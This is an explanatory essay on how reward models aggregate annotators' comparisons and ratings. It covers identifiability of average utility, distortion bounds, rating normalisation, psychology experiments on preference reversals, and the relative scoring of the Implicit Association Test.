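Pooled comparisons can still rank answers by average utility when annotators disagree in certain ways. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order of average utilities if annotators' deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for each answer. Aouad and colleagues instead assume that deviations are symmetric around the average. The majority then favours the answer with the higher average utility in every pair, as in the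 table, where the two groups deviate by equal and opposite amounts. Their method replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with one that counts only wrongly predicted winners. In tests on simulated people modelled on real ones, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8% of pairs. It would not help in the Pell Grant example, where the majority chooses the answer with the lower average utility.

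### Anonymous votes can't identify the average

No other training method could reliably get that example right from the same data. If everyone in a second population prefers A by 0.29 units, A again gets 57% of the votes but now also has the higher average utility. When each vote comes from a different anonymous annotator, the two populations produce identical datasets. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that average utility is not identified when each person's choices are noiseless, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of noisy choice.

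Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility this can cost. They put every annotator's utilities between 0 and 1 and let a number k determine how consistently people choose. If each annotator makes one comparison, no method can guarantee that the best possible average utility is less than

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

times what it achieves, once there are enough possible answers. With k = 5, where someone facing the largest possible difference chooses the better answer 99.3% of the time, the ratio is 2.5. In the case behind this limit, a minority of about 10% values one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0, while the majority values the special answer at 0 and the rest at 0.044. Every pair splits evenly, so the votes give no hint that the special answer has 2.5 times the average utility of the others.

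Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted alternative beats on average, achieves this limit. A standard reward model can do worse, and with a KL constraint its worst-case loss can grow exponentially with k. These are worst-case results, so the 2.5 is not an estimate of what developers typically lose.

Pooling can cause problems even when annotators share the same values, if they judge answers by different criteria. In one Anthropic dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on it and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of cases, the one trained on the helpfulness judgements in 52%, and the one trained on both in 25%.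 They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of that range. This reduced the rate from 25% to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts.

### Averaging ratings

A reward model trained on ratings by squared error learns the average rating, so it can account for the strength of preferences, which votes don't record. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the majority gives A a 5 and B a 2 on a seven-point scale, and the minority gives A a 1 and B a 7. The averages are 3.4 for A and 4.0 for B, which matches the true difference of 0.6.

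This works only if a point on the scale means the same amount of utility to everyone. Otherwise, people who spread their scores widely get more influence than people who stay near the middle, and a difference in scale use looks like a difference in preference. Two common corrections are centring, which subtracts each annotator's average from their scores, and standardising, which then divides the result by the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose three annotators give these ratings, and the first never sees answer B:

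| | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 7 | – | 5 | A |
| Annotator 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Annotator 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | B |
| Average of raw scores | 3.67 | 3.00 | 3.33 | A |
| Average after centring | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.33 | B |
| Average after standardising | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.33 | A |

A leads on raw scores because the most generous annotator rated A but not B. Centring removes that advantage, and B wins. Annotators 2 and 3 have opposite rankings, but annotator 3 spreads the scores twice as widely, so their ranking counts for more. Standardising gives the two rankings equal weight, so they cancel out, and annotator 1's preference for A over C decides the result.

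Whether A or B should win depends on why annotator 3's scores are so spread out. Standardising corrects a distortion if annotator 3 just likes using the whole scale, but if annotator 3 really cares twice as much, it discards the information that ratings were supposed to add. When each person rates only two answers, standardising turns every pair of unequal scores into +1 and −1, which reduces each person's ratings to a vote. Standardising the Pell Grant ratings therefore makes A the winner again.

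Centring also has a drawback, because it assumes that every annotator saw equally good answers on average. An annotator who happened to get an excellent batch will therefore seem too generous. If everyone rates every answer, centring does not change the order of the answers.

Whitfill and Slocum standardised willingness-to-pay data from five annotators by dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This suits their stated aim of serving a single developer's preferences. If the aim were to average the annotators' own preferences, it would probably be desirable that this scaling removes differences in wealth, but it would also remove differences in how much people care.

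Strategic annotators can exploit either format. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. With ratings, annotators can gain more influence over the average by giving only 1s and 7s. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving strong preferences less weight is not always a defect.

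### Ratings on unknown scales

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, study how much ratings reveal when we know almost nothing about how reviewers use the scale. Each item has one true value, and each reviewer converts it into a score by a personal rule, which can be any rule that gives better items higher scores. Two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule for picking the better item is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. For example, if all values are between 0 and 1, and reviewer 1 reports the true value while reviewer 2 adds 1 to it, reviewer 2's item always gets the higher score, whichever item is better. With any number of reviewers each scoring one item, comparing the mean or median scores still isn't guaranteed to beat a coin toss.

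Surprisingly, a partly random rule is. It picks the higher-scoring item with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores, for instance

½ · (1 + gap / (1 + gap))

Suppose the items are worth 0.8 and 0.3. If reviewer 2 gets the better one, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, and the rule is right 80% of the time. If reviewer 2 gets the worse one, the scores are 1.3 and 0.8, and the rule is right 33% of the time. The average is 57%, against 50% for always picking the higher score. The rule works because the gap between the scores is larger when the generous reviewer has the better item.

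So scores contain some information beyond each person's ranking, even when the scales are completely unknown. But the gain is modest. If both reviewers had reported the true values, the rule would have been right only 67% of the time, whereas picking the higher score would always have been right. Wang and Shah also assume that an item has the same value for everyone, so all disagreement comes from scale use. Their theorem therefore doesn't help separate differences in scale use from real differences in preference.

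### Comparing intensity between people

In the Pell Grant example, saying that B is better on average assumes that one unit of utility means the same for both groups. Since comparisons only reveal utility relative to noise, the usual way to get a common unit is to assume that everyone has the same amount of noise. Under that assumption, someone who prefers B by 6 units chooses it 99.8% of the time. But the minority might prefer B by only 2 units and judge more carefully, with a third as much noise. They would choose B just as often, but A would now be better on average by 1 unit. Using ratings instead requires assuming that a point on the scale is worth the same to everyone.

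Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, connect this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, under which no voting procedure can meet a few basic requirements of efficiency and fairness. They cite the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, who in 1977 traced the impossibility to utilities that are purely ordinal and can't be compared between people. If utilities can be compared, they can be averaged. Echenique and colleagues propose measuring intensity by response times, which again requires a common standard, here a shared threshold for making a decision.

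Other ways of combining preferences can require even stronger comparisons between annotators. Maximising the utility of the worst-off annotator, for instance, requires comparing annotators' levels of utility, and each level includes an arbitrary constant that preference comparisons don't identify. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of utilities avoid this problem. They use equal weights but regard the choice of weights as a social and policy question.

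### What repeated judgements and identifiers add

Gölz and colleagues note that if one annotator compared the same answers many times, with independent noise each time, a Bradley-Terry fit would recover that person's utilities up to a constant. Even two judgements linked to the same annotator make it easy to tell apart the two populations that look identical in anonymous data. An annotator asked twice would choose A both times 54% of the time in the Pell Grant example, but 33% of the time in the population where everyone slightly prefers A.

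This does not require anyone to judge the same pair twice. Shirali and colleagues train a model on linked judgements of different pairs and use it to estimate how much preferences vary between annotators. They then use that estimate to correct the DPO loss, which approximates the average better but does not fully identify it. However, the training method has to use the links. Gölz and colleagues show that their worst-case limit still applies to standard reward models and Nash learning when each annotator makes several comparisons.

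A DPO-style loss can identify the policy that is best for the average if every type of annotator judges every pair, but Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, the loss must exclude every pair on which the types disagree. Suppose three annotators from the Pell Grant majority and two from the minority judge the pair together. When all five agree, they choose B 95% of the time, which correctly reflects the average, but they agree only about once in 9,000 attempts. A more practical option is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores.

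Developers may know only which groups people belong to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses one comparison per person together with group membership, and lets the policy give different groups different answers. The paper tests this method on comparisons simulated from human ratings of four coffees. In the worst-served group, the best single policy for that group had 1.08 times the average utility of the method's policy. The same ratio was 1.28 for Nash learning without group information. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case limit of Gölz and colleagues still applies.

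If ratings come with annotator identifiers, a developer can centre and standardise each person's scores, but estimating a person's average and spread takes more than a few scores. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a programme chair of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning, who found that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful". Having annotators rate the same answer again, ideally after they have forgotten their first score, would show how much of the spread is noise, but not whether someone with consistently wide scores cares more or just uses more of the scale. A developer could find that out by having everyone rate a few shared reference answers, but only if there is some reason to believe that the differences between those answers matter equally to everyone.

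## Psychology experiments in which choice and rating disagree

The methods described so far assume that each annotator has one set of utilities, which comparisons and ratings measure in different ways. Psychologists have tested this assumption for more than fifty years by asking people about the same options in two formats. In some of these experiments, people favour one option in the first format and the other in the second, which psychologists call a preference reversal.

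Few of the experiments exactly match the contrast between a comparison and a single-item rating. In many, participants state prices instead of ratings, and the experiments vary the number of options shown, the form of the response, or both.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value. One bet was safe, for example a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, for example a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first picked from each pair the bet they would rather play. Later they priced each bet on its own. Someone with a single set of utilities should put the higher price on the bet they picked.

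| | Price | Picked the safe bet, then priced the long shot higher | Picked the long shot, then priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (173 students) | Lowest selling price, imaginary | 83% of safe picks | 6% of long-shot picks |
| Experiment 2 (66 students) | Highest buying price, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Experiment 3 (14 students) | Lowest selling price, real money | 56% | 11% |

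In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed on every pair in which they had picked the safe bet. They weren't indifferent between the bets. Students marked the strength of each preference from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), and safe picks averaged 3.10 when the student later reversed and 3.06 when the student did not. A graded comparison would therefore not have flagged the unstable choices.

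Random errors can't explain the pattern. Suppose each student truly preferred the safe bet with probability p and sometimes gave the wrong answer by accident in either task. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295 to produce the results of the first experiment, but it can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. When p is one half, the two kinds of reversal should also be equally common, but one made up 42.5% of all responses and the other 3.1%.

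Their explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. The prize and the price are both in dollars, so the prize is an easy starting point, while a probability is hard to convert into money. One student defended his price for a long shot by noting that it was less than half the prize, although the chance of winning was only 7 in 36. Psychologists use the term scale compatibility for the idea that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the response. The second experiment supports this account. Across its 49 pairs, the ratio of the two prizes correlated with how many people priced the long shot higher (0.55) but not with how many picked the safe bet (−0.03). The difference between the possible losses strongly affected choices but had no comparable effect on prices.

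The reversals also persisted after careful instruction. In the third experiment, students answered every question three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. The experimenter interviewed 11 of the 14 afterwards and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and two refused to change anything. The other three changed only when the experimenter showed how they could lose money without playing any bets, by buying the long shot at their own price, swapping it for the safe bet and selling that back for less.

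In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study with casino patrons in Las Vegas and again found reversals, including for bets that lose money on average. The effect is weaker with buying prices, as the table shows. For the long shots, sellers in the first experiment asked on average for $3.56 more than the expected value, while buyers in the second offered 4 cents less than the expected value.

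The 1971 experiments compared people's choices with the prices they set. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which applies this literature to AI annotation, instead describes people as choosing one option and rating the other higher on a numerical scale. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found in earlier work that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on the probabilities. The experiments therefore bear more directly on Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay design than on scores from 1 to 7. If scale compatibility applies to chatbot answers, annotators who respond in dollars might give too much weight to financial benefits, such as a tip that saves the user $40, compared with a warning about a health risk.

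### The most important attribute counts for more in choice

A second kind of reversal appears even when people see both options in both tasks. In an experiment from *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988), participants considered two candidates for a production engineer job. Candidate A scored 86 for technical knowledge and 76 for human relations, and candidate B scored 78 and 91. Most participants who had to choose picked A, who scored higher on technical knowledge, the more important attribute for the job.

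Other participants did a matching task. They saw the same candidates with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. If B's human relations score is missing and someone writes 85, that person thinks a score of 85 would make B as good as A, so B's actual score of 91 must make B better. Participants typically filled in numbers that implied a preference for B.

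This is the prominence effect, in which the most important attribute influences choices more than it influences matching. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, extended the finding to other tasks. People were most likely to favour the option that was better on the most important attribute when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one, less likely when they rated the options, and least likely when they matched options or stated the difference between them in money.

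Fischer and Hawkins attribute this to how people think in each task. A choice is qualitative, so people can settle it by taking the option that is better on the most important attribute. A task that requires an amount leads them to work out how much of one attribute makes up for a lack of the other. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* instead attributes the difference to the goal of the task. People give the most important attribute more weight when they have to tell options apart than when they have to make them equal, and three studies supported this account over its competitors.

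Under either explanation, the effect remains when people are asked how strongly they prefer an option, so it would probably appear in graded comparisons as well as plain ones. If accuracy is the most important attribute of an answer, annotators would give it more weight in comparisons than in ratings, and the least weight when stating their willingness to pay. The experiments don't show which of these weights is correct. When choosing, people may neglect a large advantage on a secondary attribute, and in a matching task they may trade away something they would insist on in a choice.

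### One option or two

The 1971 experiments changed two things at once, since participants chose from pairs but priced single bets. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the response the same and changed only the number of options shown. He asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with a plan to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and the rest saw only one, and all of them said how much they would pay for each dictionary they saw.

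Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the larger one, and students who saw only one offered more if it was the intact one. The difference between the two conditions was highly significant (p < 0.001), which is good evidence that seeing both dictionaries made students value the extra entries more. The evidence that people who see only one prefer the smaller, intact dictionary is weaker (p = 0.1).

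In a second study, 112 students set salaries for two candidates for a job programming in a language called KY. One had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. When students saw the candidates together, they offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200. When they saw them separately, they offered $32,700 to the candidate with better grades and only $26,800 to the experienced one. This time the separate preference was highly significant and the joint preference was weak (p = 0.1).

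Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a reference. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect, so in separate evaluation they rely on the cover. When they see both dictionaries together, they notice that one has twice as many entries and take the number into account. In the programmer study, students who had seen only one candidate rated how clear an idea they had of each attribute, from 1 to 4. The average rating was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience.

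If this is right, giving people a reference should remove the reversal. Hsee tested the prediction on 202 students with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All the students learned that less distortion meant better sound. Half also learned that most players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices that students offered:

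| | 5 discs, less distortion | 20 discs, more distortion |
|---|---|---|
| No range given, players seen together | $228 | $204 |
| No range given, one player seen | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, players seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, one player seen | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared because students who saw only the 20-disc player offered $79 less for it when they knew that its distortion was near the worst on the market.

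### What this does to rating scales

In another study, Hsee and colleagues used a rating scale like those that annotators use. They asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential to succeed in college from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score.

| What students knew about the exam | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
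| Average score is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores range from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

The same 300-point improvement on the exam raised ratings by 0.7 points among students who knew nothing about the exam and by 5.3 points among those who knew its range. Students who knew only the average mostly distinguished scores above it from scores below it. The gap between two ratings therefore depends on what the raters know as well as how much they care, which is a problem for a reward model that treats ratings as amounts.

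When people rate an option on its own, they also compare it with others in its category. In one of Hsee's studies, a friend gave students either a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50 or a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. Students considered the friend more generous when the gift was the scarf. Hsee and colleagues describe a similar result in which people rated cyanide fishing in coral reefs as a more important problem than multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly when they saw one problem at a time, but as a less important one when they saw both. They attribute the separate ratings to people comparing cyanide fishing with other ecological problems and myeloma with other diseases. Annotators who judge each answer against others of its kind would likewise add a different constant to their ratings for each kind of prompt.

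### Attributes that suit comparison

Evaluability explains how seeing a second option can change preferences, but asking for a choice instead of a rating can also reverse them by itself. Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*, distinguish comparable attributes from enriched ones. Differences in a comparable attribute, such as price, are precise and easy to compute. An enriched attribute, such as brand name, is harder to compare but often means more when considered on its own. They propose that people give more weight to comparable attributes when choosing and to enriched attributes when rating.

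In one experiment, people who chose between products tended to prefer cheaper, lower-quality ones, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven. People who rated how likely they were to buy each product favoured more expensive, higher-quality ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. Hsee and colleagues point out that the raters also saw all the products together, so the number of products shown can't be the cause of the reversal. Telling people that microwaves cost between $99 and $299 didn't reduce the reversal, which suggests that the raters weren't simply unable to judge the price.

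In other settings, the number of options people see can matter more than the type of response they give. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* compares choosing gambles with naming a selling price for them. In both tasks, people preferred the riskier gambles when they evaluated them separately and the less risky ones when they evaluated them jointly. Some of the apparent difference between choosing and pricing in 1971 may therefore have come from people seeing two bets when they chose and one when they set a price.

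The reversal between joint and separate evaluation can also depend on how many options are evaluated together. In two studies in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017), adding a third option changed the reversal. Labelers who rank nine answers, as in InstructGPT, may therefore weigh attributes differently from labelers who compare two.

Length is a comparable attribute of chatbot answers, because an annotator can see at a glance which of two answers is longer. Tone is probably closer to a brand name, since readers respond to it directly but would struggle to say how much warmer one answer is than another. If Nowlis and Simonson's distinction carries over, comparisons would exaggerate preferences about length, and ratings would exaggerate those about tone.

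### Which format is closer to what people value

The best evidence for comparison comes from cases where people pay more for less when they evaluate options separately. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw one serving of ice cream valued 7 ounces overflowing a small cup more than 8 ounces in a cup too big for it. They also valued a dinner set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24 plus 7 more intact pieces and a few broken ones. Both preferences reversed when people saw the options side by side. According to Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post about a paper by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, people judging baseball cards separately likewise tend to value ten valuable cards more than a package of ten valuable cards and three less valuable ones. It is hard to argue that people really value the smaller amount more, since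 they had no way of noticing that it was smaller when they saw it alone.

The CD player experiment also seems to support comparison, because students who saw one player and knew the market range of distortion agreed with those who saw both players. But both distortion levels are probably too low for most listeners to hear. Students could use the market range to see how a player ranked among its competitors, but not to tell how it would sound at home. An owner would notice the difference between 5 discs and 20 every week. So the students who saw one player and knew nothing about distortion may have made the better purchase, while both the comparison and the extra information may have magnified a difference that most owners would not notice.

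This objection is especially strong for chatbots because a user normally sees only one answer and can't be annoyed that an unseen alternative was slightly shorter or better organised. If annotators choose between answers based on such differences, the reward model will learn to reward improvements that users don't experience.

However, a user who sees only one answer may still discover its faults later. The owner of the smaller dictionary never sees the larger one, but will eventually look up a term that isn't there. Similarly, a reader who sees only the well-presented oven answer, which gives 190 °C, may rate it highly and then overcook dinner. An annotator who sees both 177 °C and 190 °C knows that at least one is wrong and has a reason to check. Separate evaluation therefore looks closer to what users value for attributes they experience while reading, such as tone. A first impression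 of one answer is a poor guide to attributes whose effects come later, such as accuracy or a missing warning, and comparison helps if it leads the annotator to notice them.

Some reversals concern what people ought to value, and a better reference can't resolve those. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment about a dispute between neighbours. When participants saw two settlements together, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal split the higher rating. Hsee and colleagues think $600 was hard to evaluate alone, while unequal treatment was easy to dislike. Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni instead propose that people wanted fairness but thought they should take the larger payment, and that rating options separately leaves them freer to follow what they want. Comparison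 therefore corrects an oversight under the first explanation but suppresses a real preference under the second.

Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that annotators often have no stable preference that either comparisons or ratings could reveal. On unfamiliar or value-laden questions, people form a judgement on the spot from whatever considerations are salient, so a different format can produce a different judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. When neither is clearly better, the choice of format partly determines which considerations count, and a developer would have to justify that choice on grounds other than measurement accuracy.

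We can't know whether these findings apply to AI answers until someone tests them there. The experiments mostly used students who judged a few imaginary products, with two conflicting attributes listed in a line or two. Annotators read whole texts, have to find the differences themselves, and may judge hundreds of answers. Hsee and colleagues note that people who evaluate options one after another can compare each with those they remember, so an experienced annotator never judges an answer purely in isolation. Such an annotator may also have learned what a good answer looks like, which would weaken the evaluability effect, as the range information did for the CD players.

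Experiments that collect both ratings and comparisons of the same AI answers can test the evaluability hypothesis. It predicts that the two formats should disagree most when one answer has an error that is hard to notice when that answer is seen alone and the other has an obvious cosmetic flaw. The disagreement should shrink if raters first see examples of very good and very bad answers to the same prompt. If it doesn't, the difference between choosing and scoring is a more likely cause than the lack of a reference answer, and showing raters more examples won't make ratings and comparisons agree.

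## The Implicit Association Test and the problem of a comparison category

Attitude researchers can measure how someone feels about one group of people, or how much more that person likes one group than another. Their best-known instrument, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), measures the second, and psychologists have argued since 1998 about what its scores mean. Many of their arguments also apply to an annotator's "prefers A" label. Those based on arithmetic that the IAT and the label share apply directly, but those based on how people sort words under time pressure are only analogies until someone tests them on annotators.

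### How the test works

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the IAT to measure attitudes that people may not want to report or may not know they have. Participants respond with two keys, one for each hand. In the version about race, they go through five steps:

1. They sort first names, pressing left for names more common among Black Americans and right for names more common among White Americans.
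2. They sort words, pressing left for pleasant ones ("lucky") and right for unpleasant ones ("poison").
3. Names and words alternate. The left key now stands for Black names and pleasant words, and the right key for White names and unpleasant words.
4. They sort names alone again, with the sides swapped.
5. Names and words alternate again, but White names now share the left key with pleasant words, and Black names share the right key with unpleasant words.

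Half the participants do the two combined tasks in the opposite order. Someone who associates pleasant things more strongly with White names than with Black names should find step 5 easier than step 3, and so respond faster in step 5.

In an experiment with 26 White students, responses were on average 179 milliseconds faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did. Only one student was faster with the opposite pairing. Yet on a questionnaire, 19 of the 26 had rated Black people as favourably as White people or more favourably.

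The standard version now has seven blocks of trials, four of them combined tasks, as *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* explains. Researchers convert the times into a D score:

D = (average time in one combined task − average time in the other) / standard deviation of the person's times in both

Suppose someone averages 900 milliseconds in one combined task and 750 in the other, with a standard deviation of 300. Their D score is 0.5. A second person with the same gap but a standard deviation of 600 scores only 0.25. The D score measures an effect relative to the person's own variability, much as a Bradley-Terry fit measures utility differences relative to noise. It ranges from −2 to 2, and a person reaches either end only if their response times differ between the two tasks but don't vary within either one.

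Nobody asks IAT participants for their attitude. Greenwald and Lai (2020) call a measure direct when people respond to an instruction to report what is being measured. Preference labels are direct in this sense, so the IAT can't show that annotators have hidden preferences. The IAT and the label both involve subtracting one option's evaluation from another's.

### One score for four associations

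An IAT about two categories, A and B, involves four associations: A with good, A with bad, B with good, and B with bad. If we give each association a strength, and assume that all four affect response times equally, the score is

score = (A with good − A with bad) − (B with good − B with bad)

Each bracket is the person's net attitude to one category. Four people with very different attitudes can get the same score:

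| | A with good | A with bad | B with good | B with bad | Net attitude to A | Net attitude to B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes A, neutral about B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral about A, dislikes B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Likes both | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Dislikes both | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −3 | 2 |

In *Moving Beyond the Relative Assessment of Implicit Biases*, O'Shea and Wiers (2020) argue that this ambiguity limits what psychologists can learn from the test. A relative score can't distinguish warmth towards one's own group from hostility towards another. If a training course lowers White participants' scores, the drop doesn't show whether they now feel better about Black people or less attached to White people.

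A "prefers A" label has the same ambiguity as an IAT score, because both depend only on a difference. If the net attitudes in the table were four annotators' utilities for two chatbot answers, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that each annotator chooses A 88% of the time.

O'Shea and Wiers also analysed how more than 350,000 White visitors to Project Implicit, a website where people can take the test, answered direct questions. When asked which group they preferred, on a scale from −3 to 3, these visitors had a slight average preference for White people (0.29). When asked separately how warm they felt towards each group, they reported warmth towards both on average, with means of 7.06 for Black people and 7.28 for White people, well above the neutral point of 5.5.

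However, people may hide hostility on either kind of question. O'Shea and Wiers suspect that they do so more on separate ratings, because they can explain a relative preference as loyalty to their own group but can't easily excuse open dislike of another group. They also point out that people who see two warmth scales side by side will probably base one rating on the other, which makes the ratings partly relative. Ratings are also partly relative in datasets where annotators score several answers shown together.

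The relative question did predict another attitude better. Its correlation with a questionnaire about whether it is appropriate to treat people according to racial stereotypes was 0.33, compared with −0.22 for warmth towards Black people and 0.03 for warmth towards White people. But that questionnaire is about treating groups differently, which favours a question about the difference between groups. A fairer test would have compared the relative question with the difference between the two warmth ratings.

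A study of snacks had the opposite result. Participants took an IAT comparing fruit with chocolate and then received one or the other to eat during a film. The relative score didn't predict how much they ate. Meissner and Rothermund also used the pattern of errors in the test to estimate attitudes to chocolate separately, and this estimate did predict how much chocolate participants ate. Which measure is better therefore seems to depend on whether the predicted behaviour is a choice between two things or a response to one.

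### Measuring one category at a time

The obvious remedy is to remove category B. The single-category or single-target IAT, one of the methods in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* (2025), differs from the IAT only in that each combined task contains one attitude object. Participants might sort Black names together with pleasant words in one task and with unpleasant words in the next.

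The Go/No-go Association Task also drops the second key. Participants press a key when an item belongs to either of two categories, such as "Black people" and "good", and do nothing when it belongs to neither. In the next block, "bad" replaces "good". The difference in speed or errors between the blocks measures the attitude.

Neither test has replaced the IAT. *Effects of Cyberball on cognitive vulnerability for suicide in youth*, which used an IAT about life and death, cites a meta-analysis that found an average internal consistency of 0.80 for the IAT and an average correlation of 0.50 between people's scores on two occasions. If both occasions are equally reliable, a correlation of 0.50 means that only half of the variation in scores reflects stable differences between people. O'Shea and Wiers report that measures designed for one category are generally even less reliable.

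Part of the disadvantage may come from having fewer trials. Researchers can split an ordinary IAT into separate scores for each category, but each score then uses only half the responses. By the standard formula for test length, halving a test lowers a reliability of 0.80 to 0.67. A 2005 study by Nosek, Greenwald and Banaji is consistent with this explanation. Relative IAT scores matched people's stated attitudes better than the separate scores did, but the advantage disappeared when both were calculated from the same number of trials.

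Separate scores also include the effects of response habits that subtraction would remove. O'Shea and Wiers describe a test in which participants answer "yes" or "no" according to a rule such as "respond as if insects are positive". People are quicker to say yes than no, especially about positive words, so attitudes to insects come out neutral instead of negative. If participants also do the test for flowers, the habit affects both scores equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Subtracting one of an annotator's ratings from another removes that annotator's generosity in the same way.

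A one-category test doesn't guarantee an absolute score either. Hussey and colleagues used a test designed to score each category separately and found that changing the contrasting category still changed the score for the category of interest. O'Shea and Wiers suggest that a test might avoid this if each block of trials had only one focal category. But people can also supply their own comparison, as in the experiments where they judged a gift against others of its kind. An annotator who sees only one answer may therefore still compare it with something the developer doesn't know about.

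### The zero point

Greenwald and colleagues treated a score of zero on the IAT as indicating no preference. In 2006 the psychologists Hart Blanton and James Jaccard objected that the scale was arbitrary and that researchers therefore couldn't use it to say who was neutral and who had a weak or strong bias.

A score of zero means that a person did both tasks equally fast, but it means equal attitudes only if nothing else makes one task easier. Greenwald and colleagues had noted that White students might know the Black names less well, and that people tend to like familiar things more. Suppose this adds 60 milliseconds to everyone's score. A student with no preference between the groups would then score 60, and a student who scored zero would prefer Black people.

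The order of the tasks can shift scores too. In an experiment with flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons, the average effect was 223 milliseconds when participants did the easier combination first and 129 when they did it second. Researchers can balance the order across a group, but each person takes the test in only one order.

Greenwald, Nosek and Sriram replied to Blanton and Jaccard with data on political attitudes, which people have less reason to hide. IAT scores closely followed stated preferences between candidates, and O'Shea and Wiers take this as evidence that a score of zero indicates neutrality or ambivalence. One of the 1998 experiments, with only about 30 participants, offers tentative support for the same interpretation. Korean American and Japanese American students had opposite scores on a test with Korean and Japanese names, and the trend lines for the two groups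 met near zero among students with little involvement in either culture.

This is reasonable evidence that zero is neutral for political candidates, but it can't establish a neutral point for names that differ in familiarity. If the zero point were off by the same amount for every participant, their ranking wouldn't change, so researchers could still say who had the stronger relative preference. But they couldn't rely on a count such as 25 out of 26 students preferring White people, because that count depends on where the neutral point is.

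Comparisons of chatbot answers have this problem at a 50% choice rate. Suppose annotators like long answers, and length alone raises a long answer's Bradley-Terry score by 0.4 relative to a short one's. If the two answers split the votes evenly, the short one is better by 0.4 on everything else. An even split therefore shows that the answers appeal equally to annotators, but not that they are equally good. Adding a "none of these" option, as many choice surveys do, wouldn't remove the bonus for length.

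### When the comparison changes the attitude

O'Shea and Wiers describe two IATs about smoking by Robinson and colleagues. Participants favoured not smoking over smoking in one, and smoking over stealing in the other. Somebody who ranks not smoking first, smoking second and stealing third would produce both results without any change in their attitude to smoking. Similarly, an answer that wins against a weak alternative and loses to a strong one poses no problem for a reward model.

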